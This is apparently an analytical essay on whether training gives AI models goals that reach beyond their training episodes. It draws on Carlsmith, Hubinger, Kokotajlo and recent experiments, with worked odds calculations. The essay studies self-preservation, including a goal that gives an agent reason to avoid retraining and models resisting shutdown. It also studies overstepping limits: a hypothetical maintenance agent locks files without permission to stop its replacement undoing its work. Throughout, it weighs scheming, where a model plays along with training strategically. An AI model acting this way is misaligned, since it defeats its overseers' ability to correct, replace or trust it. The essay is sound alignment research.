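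The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that long-term goals are hard to produce even on purpose. One obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a later result, which gets harder as the delay grows. Training feedback also tends to cover short spans, and it strengthens whatever produced the visible actions within them. A long-term goal that leads to the same actions as a short-term one over such a span gets no feedback of its own. Pope therefore expects developers to build long-term behaviour out of short pieces. They might train a language model to write that a company's stock must go up, and separately to respond competently to many situations, then run it in a continuous loop. If developers need such methods to produce long-term behaviour on purpose, he thinks, long-term goals are unlikely to appear by accident.

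Wheaton similarly concludes that producing a very long-term goal would probably require training that lasts at least as long as the goal's horizon, so a goal spanning decades might need decades of data. Rewarding a model for what happens in a later episode would just make the episode longer. Wheaton also expects developers to begin with short tasks, so that a model learns what they want and adopts it as its goal before it has any long-term goals to protect.

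Both arguments are stronger against long-term skill than against long-term concern. Planning a ten-year project well probably requires feedback on how long plans turn out. But the simplicity argument only requires a model to learn "the code works" without also learning a time limit, and a model doesn't need delayed feedback to leave something out. Pope's own example of the company's stock contains no end date. Carlsmith compares training to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about what happens in a trillion years. Some humans have that concern anyway. So a process with a limited horizon can produce a mind with a longer one, though the comparison doesn't show that this usually happens.

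Wheaton's point about the order of learning faces another difficulty. The developers of a coding agent presumably want its code to go on working after the tests have run. A model that understood them perfectly and adopted their goal would have no reason to add a time limit, so it could end up with the unlimited goal. That goal might be harmless if the model had also adopted the developers' other wishes, such as their wish to stay in control of it.

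Wheaton also assumes that a varied training set will contain cases that separate the intended goal from its rivals, because it is hard to imagine a rival that fits every case. But such a rival is easy to imagine for the coding pair, since a training set could cover every programming language and every kind of bug without including a case where the agent must choose between passing today's tests and serving next year's users.

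### Longer episodes

The span over which Shah makes his prediction may be growing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks, and notes that such models may act over hours, days or even weeks. Those figures describe models in use, and their training episodes could have been shorter. According to *KLong* (2026), a full task for its research agent can take more than twelve hours, which makes reinforcement learning on complete tasks infeasible. Its developers instead cut tasks off at a time limit and raised the limit in stages.

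Lengthening the episode moves T but doesn't settle whether the goal stops there. Carlsmith points out that the gradient argument applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month. With month-long episodes, training can penalise a model for ignoring the coming weeks, but no training process on Earth can respond to the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Training would still penalise a model that sacrificed this month's reward for those galaxies, though a model that cared about them could avoid the penalty by playing along with training for strategic reasons.

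He still suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on long episodes will have more practice reasoning about distant consequences and will predict them better, and these habits could be part of a tendency to scheme. He also has a vaguer sense that a model under pressure to care about a whole month might go on to care about the indefinite future, but he cannot find a justification for it. Simplicity does not obviously justify this, since "five minutes" is not clearly simpler than "a month".

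The calculation of odds gives some support to both halves of this view. If the two durations are equally simple, k stays the same, but there may be fewer conflict episodes. Spending an hour to prevent a failure next week lowers reward when the episode lasts an hour, but may raise it when the episode lasts a month. Trades like this, which count against the unlimited goal in hour-long episodes, become good planning in month-long ones. Only trades whose benefit comes more than a month later can still distinguish the two goals.

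Raising the limit in stages also penalises a goal with a fixed duration. If a model learned to care about exactly two hours and its developers then moved to four-hour episodes, it would neglect the second half of each episode and lose reward. The main remaining candidates are a goal that lasts until the current episode ends, whenever that may be, and a goal with no limit. The first needs a more complicated stopping rule, as the stamp collector's daily deadline did.

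### Good performance that favours long-term goals

The gradient argument assumes that training never pushes a model towards beyond-episode goals. Joe Collman disputes this in a comment on the post version of Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*. In his view, Carlsmith's definition of the episode can settle which events cause the updates to a model, but not which goals those updates encourage. An update changes how the network behaves both inside and outside the episode. Collman argues that the effects outside are just as direct, only harder to predict. His analogy is that anyone who keeps x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they are trying to control.

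If models that do well within the episode are more likely to have some beyond-episode goal, training pushes models towards that goal, even if a model could do equally well without it. In Collman's clearest example, which is deliberately artificial, developers with excellent tools for reading a network's internals could reward any sign that it cares about the distant future. All the reward would arrive within the episode, but it would plainly train the model to have a long-term goal.

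Carlsmith concedes that a longer-term goal may sometimes earn more reward. "Maximize gold coins over all time" might be a simpler goal that leaves the network more capacity for collecting coins. If a supervisor rewards actions for their predicted effect on profits, and predicts well enough, a model that really wants long-term profit might also score highest. Carlsmith accepts that it is natural to describe such cases as direct pressure towards the longer-term goal, but he keeps his definition of the episode.

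Whatever the right use of "direct", these cases weaken the argument from λ, which assumed a perfect planner and a reward equal to U_T. Without those assumptions, an ordinary episode might slightly favour the unlimited goal. If m episodes each multiply its odds by a factor c, the odds become

2ᵏcᵐ / bⁿ

With k = 10, b = 2 and c = 1.01, a thousand such episodes raise the number of conflict episodes needed from 10 to 25, so common episodes can outweigh a strong penalty in rare ones even if each has only a small effect.

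Collman is unsure how much active pressure towards beyond-episode goals to expect, apart from their being more common or simpler, and he allows that adversarial training might in principle overcome it. For a coding agent, this pressure depends largely on how its work is graded. Tests that run once, at the end of the session, give no extra credit for a repair that will last, but a reviewer who marks down fragile code does. An agent that cared about next year's users might satisfy that reviewer more reliably than one that cared only until the review was finished.

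## The reply that context sets the limit without a deadline in the goal

Some critics of premise 1 think an AI system's situation could limit its goals in time, even if the goals mention no deadline. A chess player who wants to win this game, for example, has a goal with no date in it, yet nothing that happens after checkmate can make the win better or worse. If the situation sets the limit in this way, the goal needs no extra clause to produce time-limited behaviour, so it is no less simple.

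Carlsmith counts a goal as "within-episode" whenever the model does not, in practice, care about anything after the episode, so the goal need not contain a deadline. It might concern the model's own output, be active only in certain situations, or refer to "this task" or "me".

### Goals about the answer itself

Carlsmith's model that values honest answers has a goal of the first sort. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls standards such as honesty principles. He uses the terms so that goals are mostly about consequences and principles are about other properties of an action, though he admits the distinction is not sharp. He also lists keeping promises and doing what a particular person would approve of if they knew the facts as principles.

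Whether the coding agent's goal "submit correct code" ends with the episode depends on what the agent means by correct. If correct means meeting the specification, nothing after submission matters. But suppose the agent has learned that good code will run for years. It could then improve its submission by adding a routine that stops other programs from overwriting the patch. After submitting, it would do nothing more, because its score could no longer change. The patch would still protect next year's service, much as an agent with the unlimited goal would want.

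It also matters how many submissions the goal covers. Each training session produces one, so the reward fits a goal about the present submission, q(c), and equally well a goal about every submission the agent will ever make:

q(c₁) + q(c₂) + q(c₃) + …

An agent with the second goal has a reason to stay in service and avoid retraining, since both affect how much correct code it will submit in future. Honesty is ambiguous in the same way. Most people who value honesty would not tell a lie today to tell more truths next year, but a model that treated honest answers as something to accumulate might. Only the first reading keeps the goal within the episode, and "be honest" does not obviously favour either.

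### Goals that a situation switches on

Kokotajlo points out that an agent with several goals can pursue different ones in different contexts instead of always balancing them against each other. He imagines a company that maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck around it and people were begging for help. If the company were balancing the two aims, it would already be giving some of its profits to relief work abroad or preparing for a disaster at home, and it does neither. He and two colleagues gave probabilities of 80, 90 and 80 per cent that such "if-else" arrangements would feature prominently in the goals of Agent-3, a hypothetical system in their scenario about AI in 2027.

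A small experiment that Kokotajlo describes shows that training can produce a condition nobody intended. Researchers trained a network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top-right area. The network learned roughly to head for the top right and look for cheese only once it was there. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it. "Get the cheese" would have earned the same reward and is shorter in English, so length in English was a poor guide to what the network would learn. This condition was about place, though, and one about time might be harder or easier to learn.

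For the coding agent, the condition might be an open session with a bug report in it. There are two places where the condition could go, and they have different effects. It could govern when the agent acts:

While the session is open, maximise w(s₀) + w(s₁) + w(s₂) + …

Or it could govern which outcomes count. Let eₜ be 1 while the session is open and 0 afterwards:

Maximise e₀w(s₀) + e₁w(s₁) + e₂w(s₂) + …

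The first version does not limit how far into the future the agent's concern extends. A builder who thinks about a house only during working hours still wants it to stand after she goes home. Likewise, an agent whose goal is active only during sessions could use a session to protect its code for years. If it foresaw that it would stop caring when the session closed, it would have even more reason to arrange that protection before then.

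The second version stops at the end of the session, but it does not refute premise 1 because eₜ is itself a stopping rule. It also gives the agent a reason to keep the session open, because every extra moment of working code adds to the total. In training, a limit on turns would prevent the agent from extending the session.

Another of Kokotajlo's examples suggests a possible answer. Someone who belongs to an activist group and also has an office job may fully adopt each group's aims while she is with that group. She doesn't think about the politics of her employer's business, and she misses easy chances to help one group while she is with the other. A coding agent could be similarly absorbed in its session and never think of next year's users. That would keep its behaviour within the episode without any stopping rule. But this would be a habit of attention, and a bug report that mentioned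 next year's users might break it.

### Goals about "this task" and "me"

Carlsmith distinguishes wanting "I" to solve the maths problem from wanting anyone to solve it. This distinction matters for his example of the letter to the world, because the letter might get the problem solved, but not by the model. If the model also takes "I" to mean the present conversation, it can succeed only while that conversation is running. Similarly, "this task" refers to a different task in each session, as "today" refers to a different day each time it is used, so a model could have the same goal throughout training without keeping a list of deadlines.

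"I" is more ambiguous for a language model than for a person. *The Pando Problem*, a post on individuality in AI, distinguishes the partner in a single conversation from the whole model, whose parameters can run many conversations at once. If "I" is the whole model, then "I" could solve the problem in another session next week, so the goal extends beyond the episode.

Some researchers expect models to begin reinforcement learning with the broader self-concept. Much of the text they learn from refers to an AI by its model's name, as though it were a single individual, and developers try to give it the same character in every conversation. But a model's sense of itself may be weak enough for reinforcement learning to narrow it with a small change. Narrowing "I" from the model to the conversation might turn a beyond-episode goal into a within-episode one without changing the rest of the goal.

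Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed what "I" refers to for language models and measured the effects. They trained versions of each of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. One version learned to use "I" for its parameters, another for the running process and its current context, and others for a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between options.

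Before this training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. That counts against the idea that models identify with their parameters by default, although one question about copies may not predict how a model understands "I" in a goal. Versions that had learned to identify with their parameters said "me" 70 per cent of the time, and those that had learned to identify with the running process never did. So fairly light training can change what models count as themselves, at least in what they say.

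The versions that identified only with the running process accepted being shut down and replaced by an identical copy in 11 per cent of responses, compared with 47 per cent before the training. A model that wants to be the one that solves the problem, and believes it will end when the conversation does, has a similar reason to prolong the conversation.

Models with a narrow view of themselves also made choices that reached beyond their own lifetime. In another scenario, the model prepared training data for a successor and could leave six views of identity in equal shares or give one a larger share. Versions that identified with the running process increased the share of their own view in 69 per cent of responses, even though on that view no successor could be them. They may only have been favouring statements they had just learned, and all these choices were made in hypothetical scenarios.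 Still, people who believe that death is the end make wills, and a model could likewise believe that it ends with the conversation and want things to go well afterwards.

### Tokens, turns and days

All three kinds of goal stop when something in the model's situation changes, such as a submission or the end of a conversation, whereas the episode ends at a point in calendar time. Carlsmith doubts that a model would naturally think in calendar time, especially before it has situational awareness. It might instead use some form of model time, such as the number of forward passes (single runs through the network's calculations). The same amount of model time can take different amounts of calendar time, because training may pause and restart, a simulation may run at different speeds, and a user may take a minute or a month to reply.

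He imagines an assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes, because that is what training allows. This leaves open how many days the budget would cover once the assistant worked in the real world. The same number of steps could take far longer there than in training. Suppose the coding agent, with its limits of 150 turns and 5,400 seconds, learned to care whether the code works over the next 150 turns. Those turns take at most ninety minutes in training, but about five months with a user who replies once a day.

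Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely. An episode covers a period of calendar time, so a goal whose limit the model measures in some other unit would stay within the episode only by coincidence. A mismatch could also make the limit too short, but an agent that stopped caring after 50 turns would lose reward on every task that needed 60. An agent that cares for too long loses reward only in conflict episodes, so that error is more likely to survive training.

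Experiments support the claim that language models do not perceive calendar time directly. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model does no computation while it waits for a user, so a short message that took an hour to write looks the same as one that took a few seconds. The model could estimate how long its own replies take from their length if it knew its speed, but *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that it usually doesn't. For example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one.

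The difference between the two kinds of time is clearest in negotiations between AI agents. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents bargain over a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, the agents reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes, stated only at the start, they reached a deal 4 per cent of the time. Telling them at each turn how many seconds remained raised this to 32 per cent.

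Those agents had no clock, whereas current coding agents can look up the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to work for set periods, and GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs. This skill depends on cues. When asked how long a finished job had taken, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 with the record of its session in view, and by a factor of 5.38 without timestamps and similar clues. Current agents can therefore follow a calendar limit if they have one. But Carlsmith's point concerns the earlier stage when an agent's goals form, and an agent that later learns to read a clock need not add a date to a goal it already has.

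A critic could reply that if the model has no clear sense of time, it has not learned "for all time" either. This is a good objection to the idea that the model represents U∞ as an explicit sum, but the simplicity argument needs only a goal with no temporal content. A poor sense of time makes both an explicit "for ever" and an explicit "until the episode ends" unlikely, which leaves a goal such as "the code works", with no mention of when.

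Whether that goal is unlimited depends on how the model applies it after learning that time continues past the session. The model might judge next year's code by the same standard as today's, which would make the goal unlimited. Or it might treat working code as something that matters only during a job, because it has only ever pursued working code during jobs. Kokotajlo thinks that how an agent extends its goals to very unfamiliar situations may be partly random and hard to predict. He compares this to students in a philosophy class who share values but disagree about strange thought experiments.

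So Carlsmith's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the simplicity argument does. He says only that the model's goals become more likely to extend beyond the episode "in some sense". A budget of 150 turns that stretches to five months fits that description but is still a limit. Whether it could motivate scheming would depend on whether the agent could gain anything by waiting within those five months.

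### A deployment without the usual cues

Suppose a company gives the coding agent the ongoing job of maintaining its payment software. The agent's changes now take effect immediately, instead of being submitted as a patch at the end of a session. It has no turn limit, and it keeps notes in a file that it reads each time it restarts. On Monday it repairs a fault. On Thursday it reads its note about the repair and learns that the company will replace it next month with another model, which is likely to undo the repair. The agent could lock the repaired files so that its successor can't change them, but it does not have permission to.

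If the agent wants to submit correct code, its behaviour depends on what now counts as a submission. If each edit counts, Monday's repair is finished and locking the files would add nothing to it. But the agent may come to treat the whole payment system as its output, since it is always working on the system and never hands it over. The quality of its output is then the quality of the system at each moment, and q(c) has become w(sₜ), a measure of the state of the world. The agent, which in training was indifferent to later events, now has a reason to lock the files.

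If a bug report activates the goal, the result depends on whether that cue ever disappears. Monday's report may still be open in the notes, so the goal becomes active again each time the agent reads them. If the condition determines only when the agent acts on the goal, the agent will lock the files, because it cares about next month while the goal is active. If the condition determines which outcomes count, the agent will want the report to stay open, and it may lock the files if it expects the report to still be open when its successor takes over. If nobody files bug reports in this job, the goal may never become active, and it is hard to say what the agent would do.

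An agent that wants to complete "this task" itself has to decide whether Monday's agent was the same "I". If not, the repair was someone else's task and the agent has no reason to protect it. The notes make it more tempting to conclude that the two are the same. When Hao and Ho asked models which parts of themselves to carry over into a new deployment, those that identified with the running process and its context chose to keep their stored history and memory 32 percentage points more often than before, even though by their own definition they ended with the process and that history was not them. An agent that identified with its notes in this way would last as long as the file. It might also see keeping the software sound as one continuing task, and the replacement as a threat to completing it.

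Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as a task needed, whatever period they requested. When they asked for 16 times as long, it typically ran about one and a half times as long on most kinds of task, but about eight times as long on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. These figures measure how long it worked, and an agent may care about an outcome for a longer or shorter time than that. But they fit the idea that finishing the task can act as a limit in ordinary sessions, and that this limit is lost when the task has no natural end.

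An explicit time limit would not necessarily work better. "Until the episode ends" also requires the agent to recognise the end of an episode, and the standing job has no such end. A limit of ninety minutes from the first message would still apply in the standing job if the agent had a clock.

### Goals about lasting states of the world

Context works best as a limit when nothing that happens after the episode can affect how well the agent has achieved its goal. This is true of winning this game or giving an honest answer. It is true of solving Carlsmith's maths problem only if the model succeeds, because a solved problem stays solved and leaves the model nothing to protect. If the model fails, it has a reason to try to get the problem solved later, for example by writing to people in the next century.

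The goal "the code works" can stop being met after the agent has achieved it. Code that passes every test today can break tomorrow, or somebody can overwrite it next week. The same is true of goals such as keeping a server secure, a company profitable or a collection of gold coins intact. Context can determine which server the agent means, when the agent works on it and whether it regards the job as its own, but none of that gives the agent a reason to be indifferent to a break-in the next morning.

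A defender of the reply can answer that the coding agent may never learn a goal of this kind, since "submit correct code" earns the same reward. This is plausible for an agent trained to fix separate bugs, where each task ends with a submission. It is less plausible for an agent trained to keep a service running, because its reward depends on the service staying up, and its submissions matter only as a means to that.

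## The reply that a time limit costs a capable model almost nothing

A critic can accept that a time limit makes a goal more complex but question by how much. Coding agents already have to know about deadlines, dates and finished jobs to do their work. If a goal can reuse that knowledge, "until the episode ends" may add so little complexity that a preference for simple goals doesn't affect whether a model learns the time limit.

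### The extra cost for a model that already knows the world

An explanation of "until the episode ends" for something that knew nothing would be long, because it would have to cover time, programming sessions and what counts as the end of one. But a capable model needs that knowledge whatever its goal is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) therefore measures a goal by its "description complexity given a good world model". The world model is what the network has already learned about how the world works, and both honest and scheming models need a good one to do well in training.

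Their main example is the goal of predicting the next token in a text. Doing this well takes enormous knowledge, but nearly all the complexity is in that knowledge. Once a model has it, the goal of keeping prediction errors small should be almost trivial to encode. They contrast this with the goal of satisfying human preferences, which they consider complex even for a model with perfect knowledge, because the goal must also specify what counts as a human preference.

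Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. He doesn't expect real networks to be so tidy, but the division makes the comparison easy to write down. If C stands for complexity,

C(model) = C(world model) + C(planning procedure) + C(goal, given the world model)

Two coding agents that differ only in their time horizon have the same first two terms. The difference between them is

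k = C(time-limited goal, given the world model) − C(unlimited goal, given the world model)

The critic claims that k is tiny. The coding agent loses reward if it runs out of turns before submitting, so it has a strong reason to learn what the end of a session is. A stopping rule would only have to use that concept.

### Goals as pointers

A goal can use a concept without storing it again by pointing to it. Hubinger describes a model that starts with a crude gold-coin detector that other objects sometimes set off. Meanwhile, its world model develops a better understanding of gold coins, because planning requires one. Gradient descent can then replace the detector with a pointer to that understanding. Hubinger thinks this could happen gradually, as a new circuit that uses the world model earns more reward and slowly replaces the old detector.

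Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this picture. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the harder concept to learn, but once a model has both concepts, a goal that amounts to "go for that" seems to be the same length whichever one it points to.

To make the pointers differ in length, he imagines a database in which concepts that take fewer parameters to represent come first. Pleasure might be at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. In binary, the first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. But this depends on a particular guess about how networks store concepts, and it doesn't explain why a concept that is easy to represent should also be easy to point to.

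Carlsmith prefers to ask how many parameters training would have to repurpose to make a concept the model already has guide its behaviour. Some concepts may need fewer parameters than others, and perhaps the concepts that mattered most during training are among those that need fewer. That would favour the time-limited goal, since the coding agent reaches the end of a session in every episode.

An unlimited goal might also require computation or parameters beyond those that encode the goal. If it leads the model to scheme, the model has to work out why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating. Hubinger argues that this takes extra computation but doesn't make the model's description longer, because the model can work it out each time from what it knows. Carlsmith thinks such reasoning could need parameters of its own. If he is right, comparing only the simplicity of the goals overstates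 the advantage of any goal that leads to scheming.

### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith makes two rough calculations of how much complexity a model could save by having a simple goal. The first concerns the cost of representing a concept such as honesty. He takes a model with a trillion parameters, or 10¹², and assumes that it uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty. He also assumes that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then

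1 per cent of 10¹² parameters = 10¹⁰ parameters

10¹⁰ parameters ÷ 10⁴ concepts = 10⁶ parameters per concept

So honesty takes at most about a million parameters. If the simplest goal that leads to scheming takes only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal saves 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's capacity. The division gives an average, so an unusually complex concept could take more. But Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative, noting that a large dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the average would be 20,000 parameters.

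This calculation assumes that the goal has to store honesty all over again. A schemer needs the concept anyway, since it has to work out what its developers want in order to play along. Carlsmith's second calculation therefore covers only the pointer:

1. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, which is about 10¹⁵.
2. There are exactly 2⁵⁰ different strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own. An efficient system of addresses therefore needs no more than 50 bits on average.
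3. Suppose the simplest goal that earns full reward without scheming has a pointer of about average length. Even if the schemer's pointer took no bits at all, the schemer would save only about 50.
4. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of 10¹², or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

The number of concepts hardly affects the result, because doubling it adds only one bit. Carlsmith expects the details of such an argument to be tricky and does not try to work them out.

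### Applying the estimates to a time limit

Carlsmith made these estimates for schemers' goals in general, comparing goals with different content, such as following instructions honestly and collecting gold. Applying them to a time limit extends their original use. Both coding goals refer to working code, so that part doesn't affect the comparison. The time-limited goal also needs a pointer to the moment when the session ends, and something that makes the agent ignore whatever happens afterwards.

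The 50-bit figure covers the second pointer but not the instruction to ignore later outcomes, which the agent has to carry out when comparing plans. An agent may already be able to do this. For example, a competent agent that is asked to keep an old version of a program running until Friday judges its plans by what happens before Friday. If the agent's own goals can use the same machinery, the instruction should add few bits. Nobody has estimated how many it would add if those goals work differently from the instructions the agent follows.

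A goal also has to settle how its concepts apply in unusual cases. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises this problem for the goal of predicting text, which must specify which data stream to predict when there are several candidates. A time-limited goal must similarly settle when a session ends if it crashes, resumes the next day or splits into two, and each answer may add bits to k. Other unclear cases, such as whether the code still works after someone has rewritten half of it, don't add to k because they arise for the unlimited goal too.

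### What language models represent about time

The critic's reply depends on models having concepts of time that a goal could use. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, provided early evidence that they do. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-2 models reading news headlines, the titles of artworks and the names of historical figures. They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimated each item's date from that activity. For the largest model, the probes explained between 75 and 89 per cent of the variation in the dates. Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a probe can recover information that the model never uses.

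Later, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such information. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, they gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the models continued in the past tense. Across 13 models, the year at which they switched from the past tense to the present or future was on average within about ten months of the end of their training data. In one model, the researchers found a single dimension of internal activity that linked the year to the tense. When they replaced its value with one from another year, the model's choice of tense changed to match.

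Larger models also seem to judge dates from a particular point in time. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. For most models, a scale centred on 2025 fitted the ratings best, with years seeming more alike the further they are from that date. The researchers chose 2025 themselves, but a rougher method that estimated the centre from the ratings gave years from 2010 to 2024 for the models with a clear centre.

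However, a model may not have a single concept of "now" for a goal to refer to. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small model in its instructions that it was some other year. The model repeated that year correctly for 94.6 per cent of the 351 years they tried, but its use of tenses shifted to match for only 1.7 per cent. Editing the model's parameters could change either the year it stated or its use of tenses, but no single edit changed both. A model with a goal that referred to "now" might therefore behave differently depending on which of these the goal relied on.

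The evidence is also better for years than for the shorter periods that matter in a coding session. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to reason more accurately about time when their internal activity places dates in order along a line. This pattern was usually clearest for years, and for months and days it depended more on the language and date format.

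Models are poor at judging how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi found only a weak correlation, between 0.35 and 0.55, between leading models' estimates and the actual times. When the harder-sounding of two tasks was the quicker one, GPT-5 correctly identified which was quicker only 18 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Without a clock, such a model would struggle to apply a goal that stopped after ninety minutes, but a goal that stopped when the session closed would not require it to estimate a duration.

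### Knowing a deadline and acting on it

A model can represent a deadline without the deadline affecting its choices. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small model. A probe of its activity could tell short-term from long-term answers 99.2 per cent of the time. But when the model was offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of between one and five years, it chose the larger sum in 47 to 53 per cent of cases, even though only the $20,000 could be paid in time.

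More capable models did much better in the same test. The leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that could meet the deadline 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Their results count for more because the critic's reply is about capable models. But the deadline was part of the user's question, and a model can obey a deadline set by someone else while having goals of its own that have no deadline.

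*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail a limit that does govern behaviour, the line width when Claude 3.5 Haiku continues fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. It counts the characters in the current line, estimates how many more will fit and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. The count occupies six dimensions of the model's activity, and changing it there changed where the model broke the line.

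Like the end of a session, this limit falls in a different place each time, and the model must work out where. A network can clearly learn such a rule and use it in its decisions. However, the model's predictions were worse whenever it misplaced a line break, so training constantly pushed it to learn the limit. Ordinary coding sessions don't similarly push an agent to stop caring about its code at the end. The line-break study therefore supports the claim that models can learn limits, but it provides little evidence on whether a model would adopt one that didn't improve its performance in training.

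Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed how much Qwen3-32B favoured later rewards. They recorded the model's activity on short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions and took the difference between the two averages. They added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model advised a user whether to take money now or more money later. At their strongest setting, in one representative layer, the model recommended the later payment in 36 per cent of answers when pushed towards the short term and 80 per cent when pushed towards the long term. For a ten-year wait, the short-term version required a reward more than 56 times as large as the long-term version did.

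These results suggest that a fairly simple change inside a model can greatly alter how it weighs the future, as the critic would expect. But the change altered the model's patience without creating a cutoff after which outcomes stopped counting. It was also a large intervention, and Mráz and Shenk warn that it may have affected related qualities such as urgency and abstraction. They made the change themselves, so the experiment does not show whether gradient descent would produce it as easily.

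### "A deadline" and "the end of this episode"

Ordinary text often mentions deadlines, so a language model learns the general concept before it starts work as a coding agent. The end of the episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is a less familiar concept, and a model without situational awareness doesn't have it to reuse.

The critic can settle for an approximate time limit, such as "until this session closes." The session closes slightly before the test results are in, but an agent with that goal would still have to produce working code, and it already knows what a session is. This simpler limit would keep the agent from caring about what happens next year. It would not help in the standing maintenance job, which has no sessions.

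Even a goal that mentions the episode may extend beyond it. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the reward for its current episode and takes this to require that nobody ever edit a certain number in a database. Such a model would have a reason to guard the database indefinitely. Similarly, a coding agent might want the test report for this session to keep showing for years that every test passed. A reference to the episode gives the goal a time limit only if it specifies when outcomes count, as well as which result the goal is about.

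How much complexity a time limit adds therefore depends on whether the model understands training before its goal forms. If it does, pointing the goal at the true end of the episode may add little complexity. If the goal forms earlier, the model doesn't yet have that concept, and only substitutes such as the end of a session are simple to add.

### Fifty bits as a share of capacity and as odds

Suppose the critic is right and specifying the time limit takes at most 50 bits. Whether that is negligible depends on why training would favour simple goals.

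The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that parameters are limited, so a simpler goal leaves more of them for getting reward. On this view, the benefit depends on the share of the model's capacity that is freed. An extra 50 parameters in a trillion could hardly make an agent better at fixing bugs, so including a time limit would barely reduce its reward.

The main rejoinder starts from a different explanation, that simpler goals are more probable before any reward is given. If each extra bit halves a goal's starting probability, as in the calculation with conflict episodes, a 50-bit difference makes the unlimited goal 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely as the time-limited one. Model size doesn't affect these odds, even though the time limit would take up only a thousandth as large a share of capacity in a network a thousand times larger.

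The table compares the two measures for pointers of different lengths, assuming one parameter per bit and ignoring all other costs.

| Concepts to choose from | Bits needed | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds for the unlimited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 250 billion | 16 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 1 in 71 billion | About 16,000 to 1 |
| 500,000 | 19 | 1 in 53 billion | About 520,000 to 1 |
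| 2⁵⁰ | 50 | 1 in 20 billion | About 10¹⁵ to 1 |

In every row, the time limit takes up a tiny share of the model's capacity, but the odds against it range from modest to overwhelming. We therefore can't infer the odds from that share without knowing how training turns extra complexity into probability. Enough conflict episodes could overcome even the longest odds.

A result called the Levin bound is one possible source for the halving rule. It concerns the probability p(f) that randomly chosen parameters make a network compute a function f:

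p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant independent of f. Each extra bit of K(f) halves the upper bound on the probability. But the bound does not determine the odds between two functions, because the simpler one's probability could be far below its own bound. K(f) also measures the complexity of everything the network does, and the goal is only part of that.

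The bound also seemed almost empty to Carlsmith in one summary he read, because given any probability distribution, one can assign short codes to whatever is likely and call it simple. He notes that others consider the result substantive and that some experiments find a preference for simple functions. He reads Hubinger as assuming that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but does not take that for granted himself.

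A very strong preference for simplicity would also count against the unlimited coding goal. Carlsmith points out that if training simply picked the simplest long-term goal, a model whose training was entirely about gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, and it could still earn full reward by scheming. He is sceptical of this prediction. Anyone who relies on odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 against the time limit has to explain why the same preference would remove the deadline from "the code works until the episode ends" but leave the code. One possible explanation is that models adopt goals connected with training more easily. But the end of an episode is connected with training too, so the pointer to it would also be shorter, which would reduce the odds against the time limit.

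## Whether training prefers the simpler goal, and by what measure

Any estimate that favours the unlimited goal assumes that it is the shorter of the two coding goals and that training favours shorter goals. The unlimited goal looks shorter in English, but a network does not store its goals in English. Writing the goals as small computer programs makes it easier to see what each one has to specify.

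### Three small programs

The following comparison is an analysis on paper and not a measurement of any network. Suppose the agent gives each of its plans a score. It could check the code once:

```
score = works(code)
```

It could check the code at every step until the session ends:

```
score = 0
t = 0
while not session_over(t):
    score = score + works(code, t)
    t = t + 1
```

Or it could check the code at every future step:

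```
score = 0
t = 0
while true:
    score = score + works(code, t)
    t = t + 1
```

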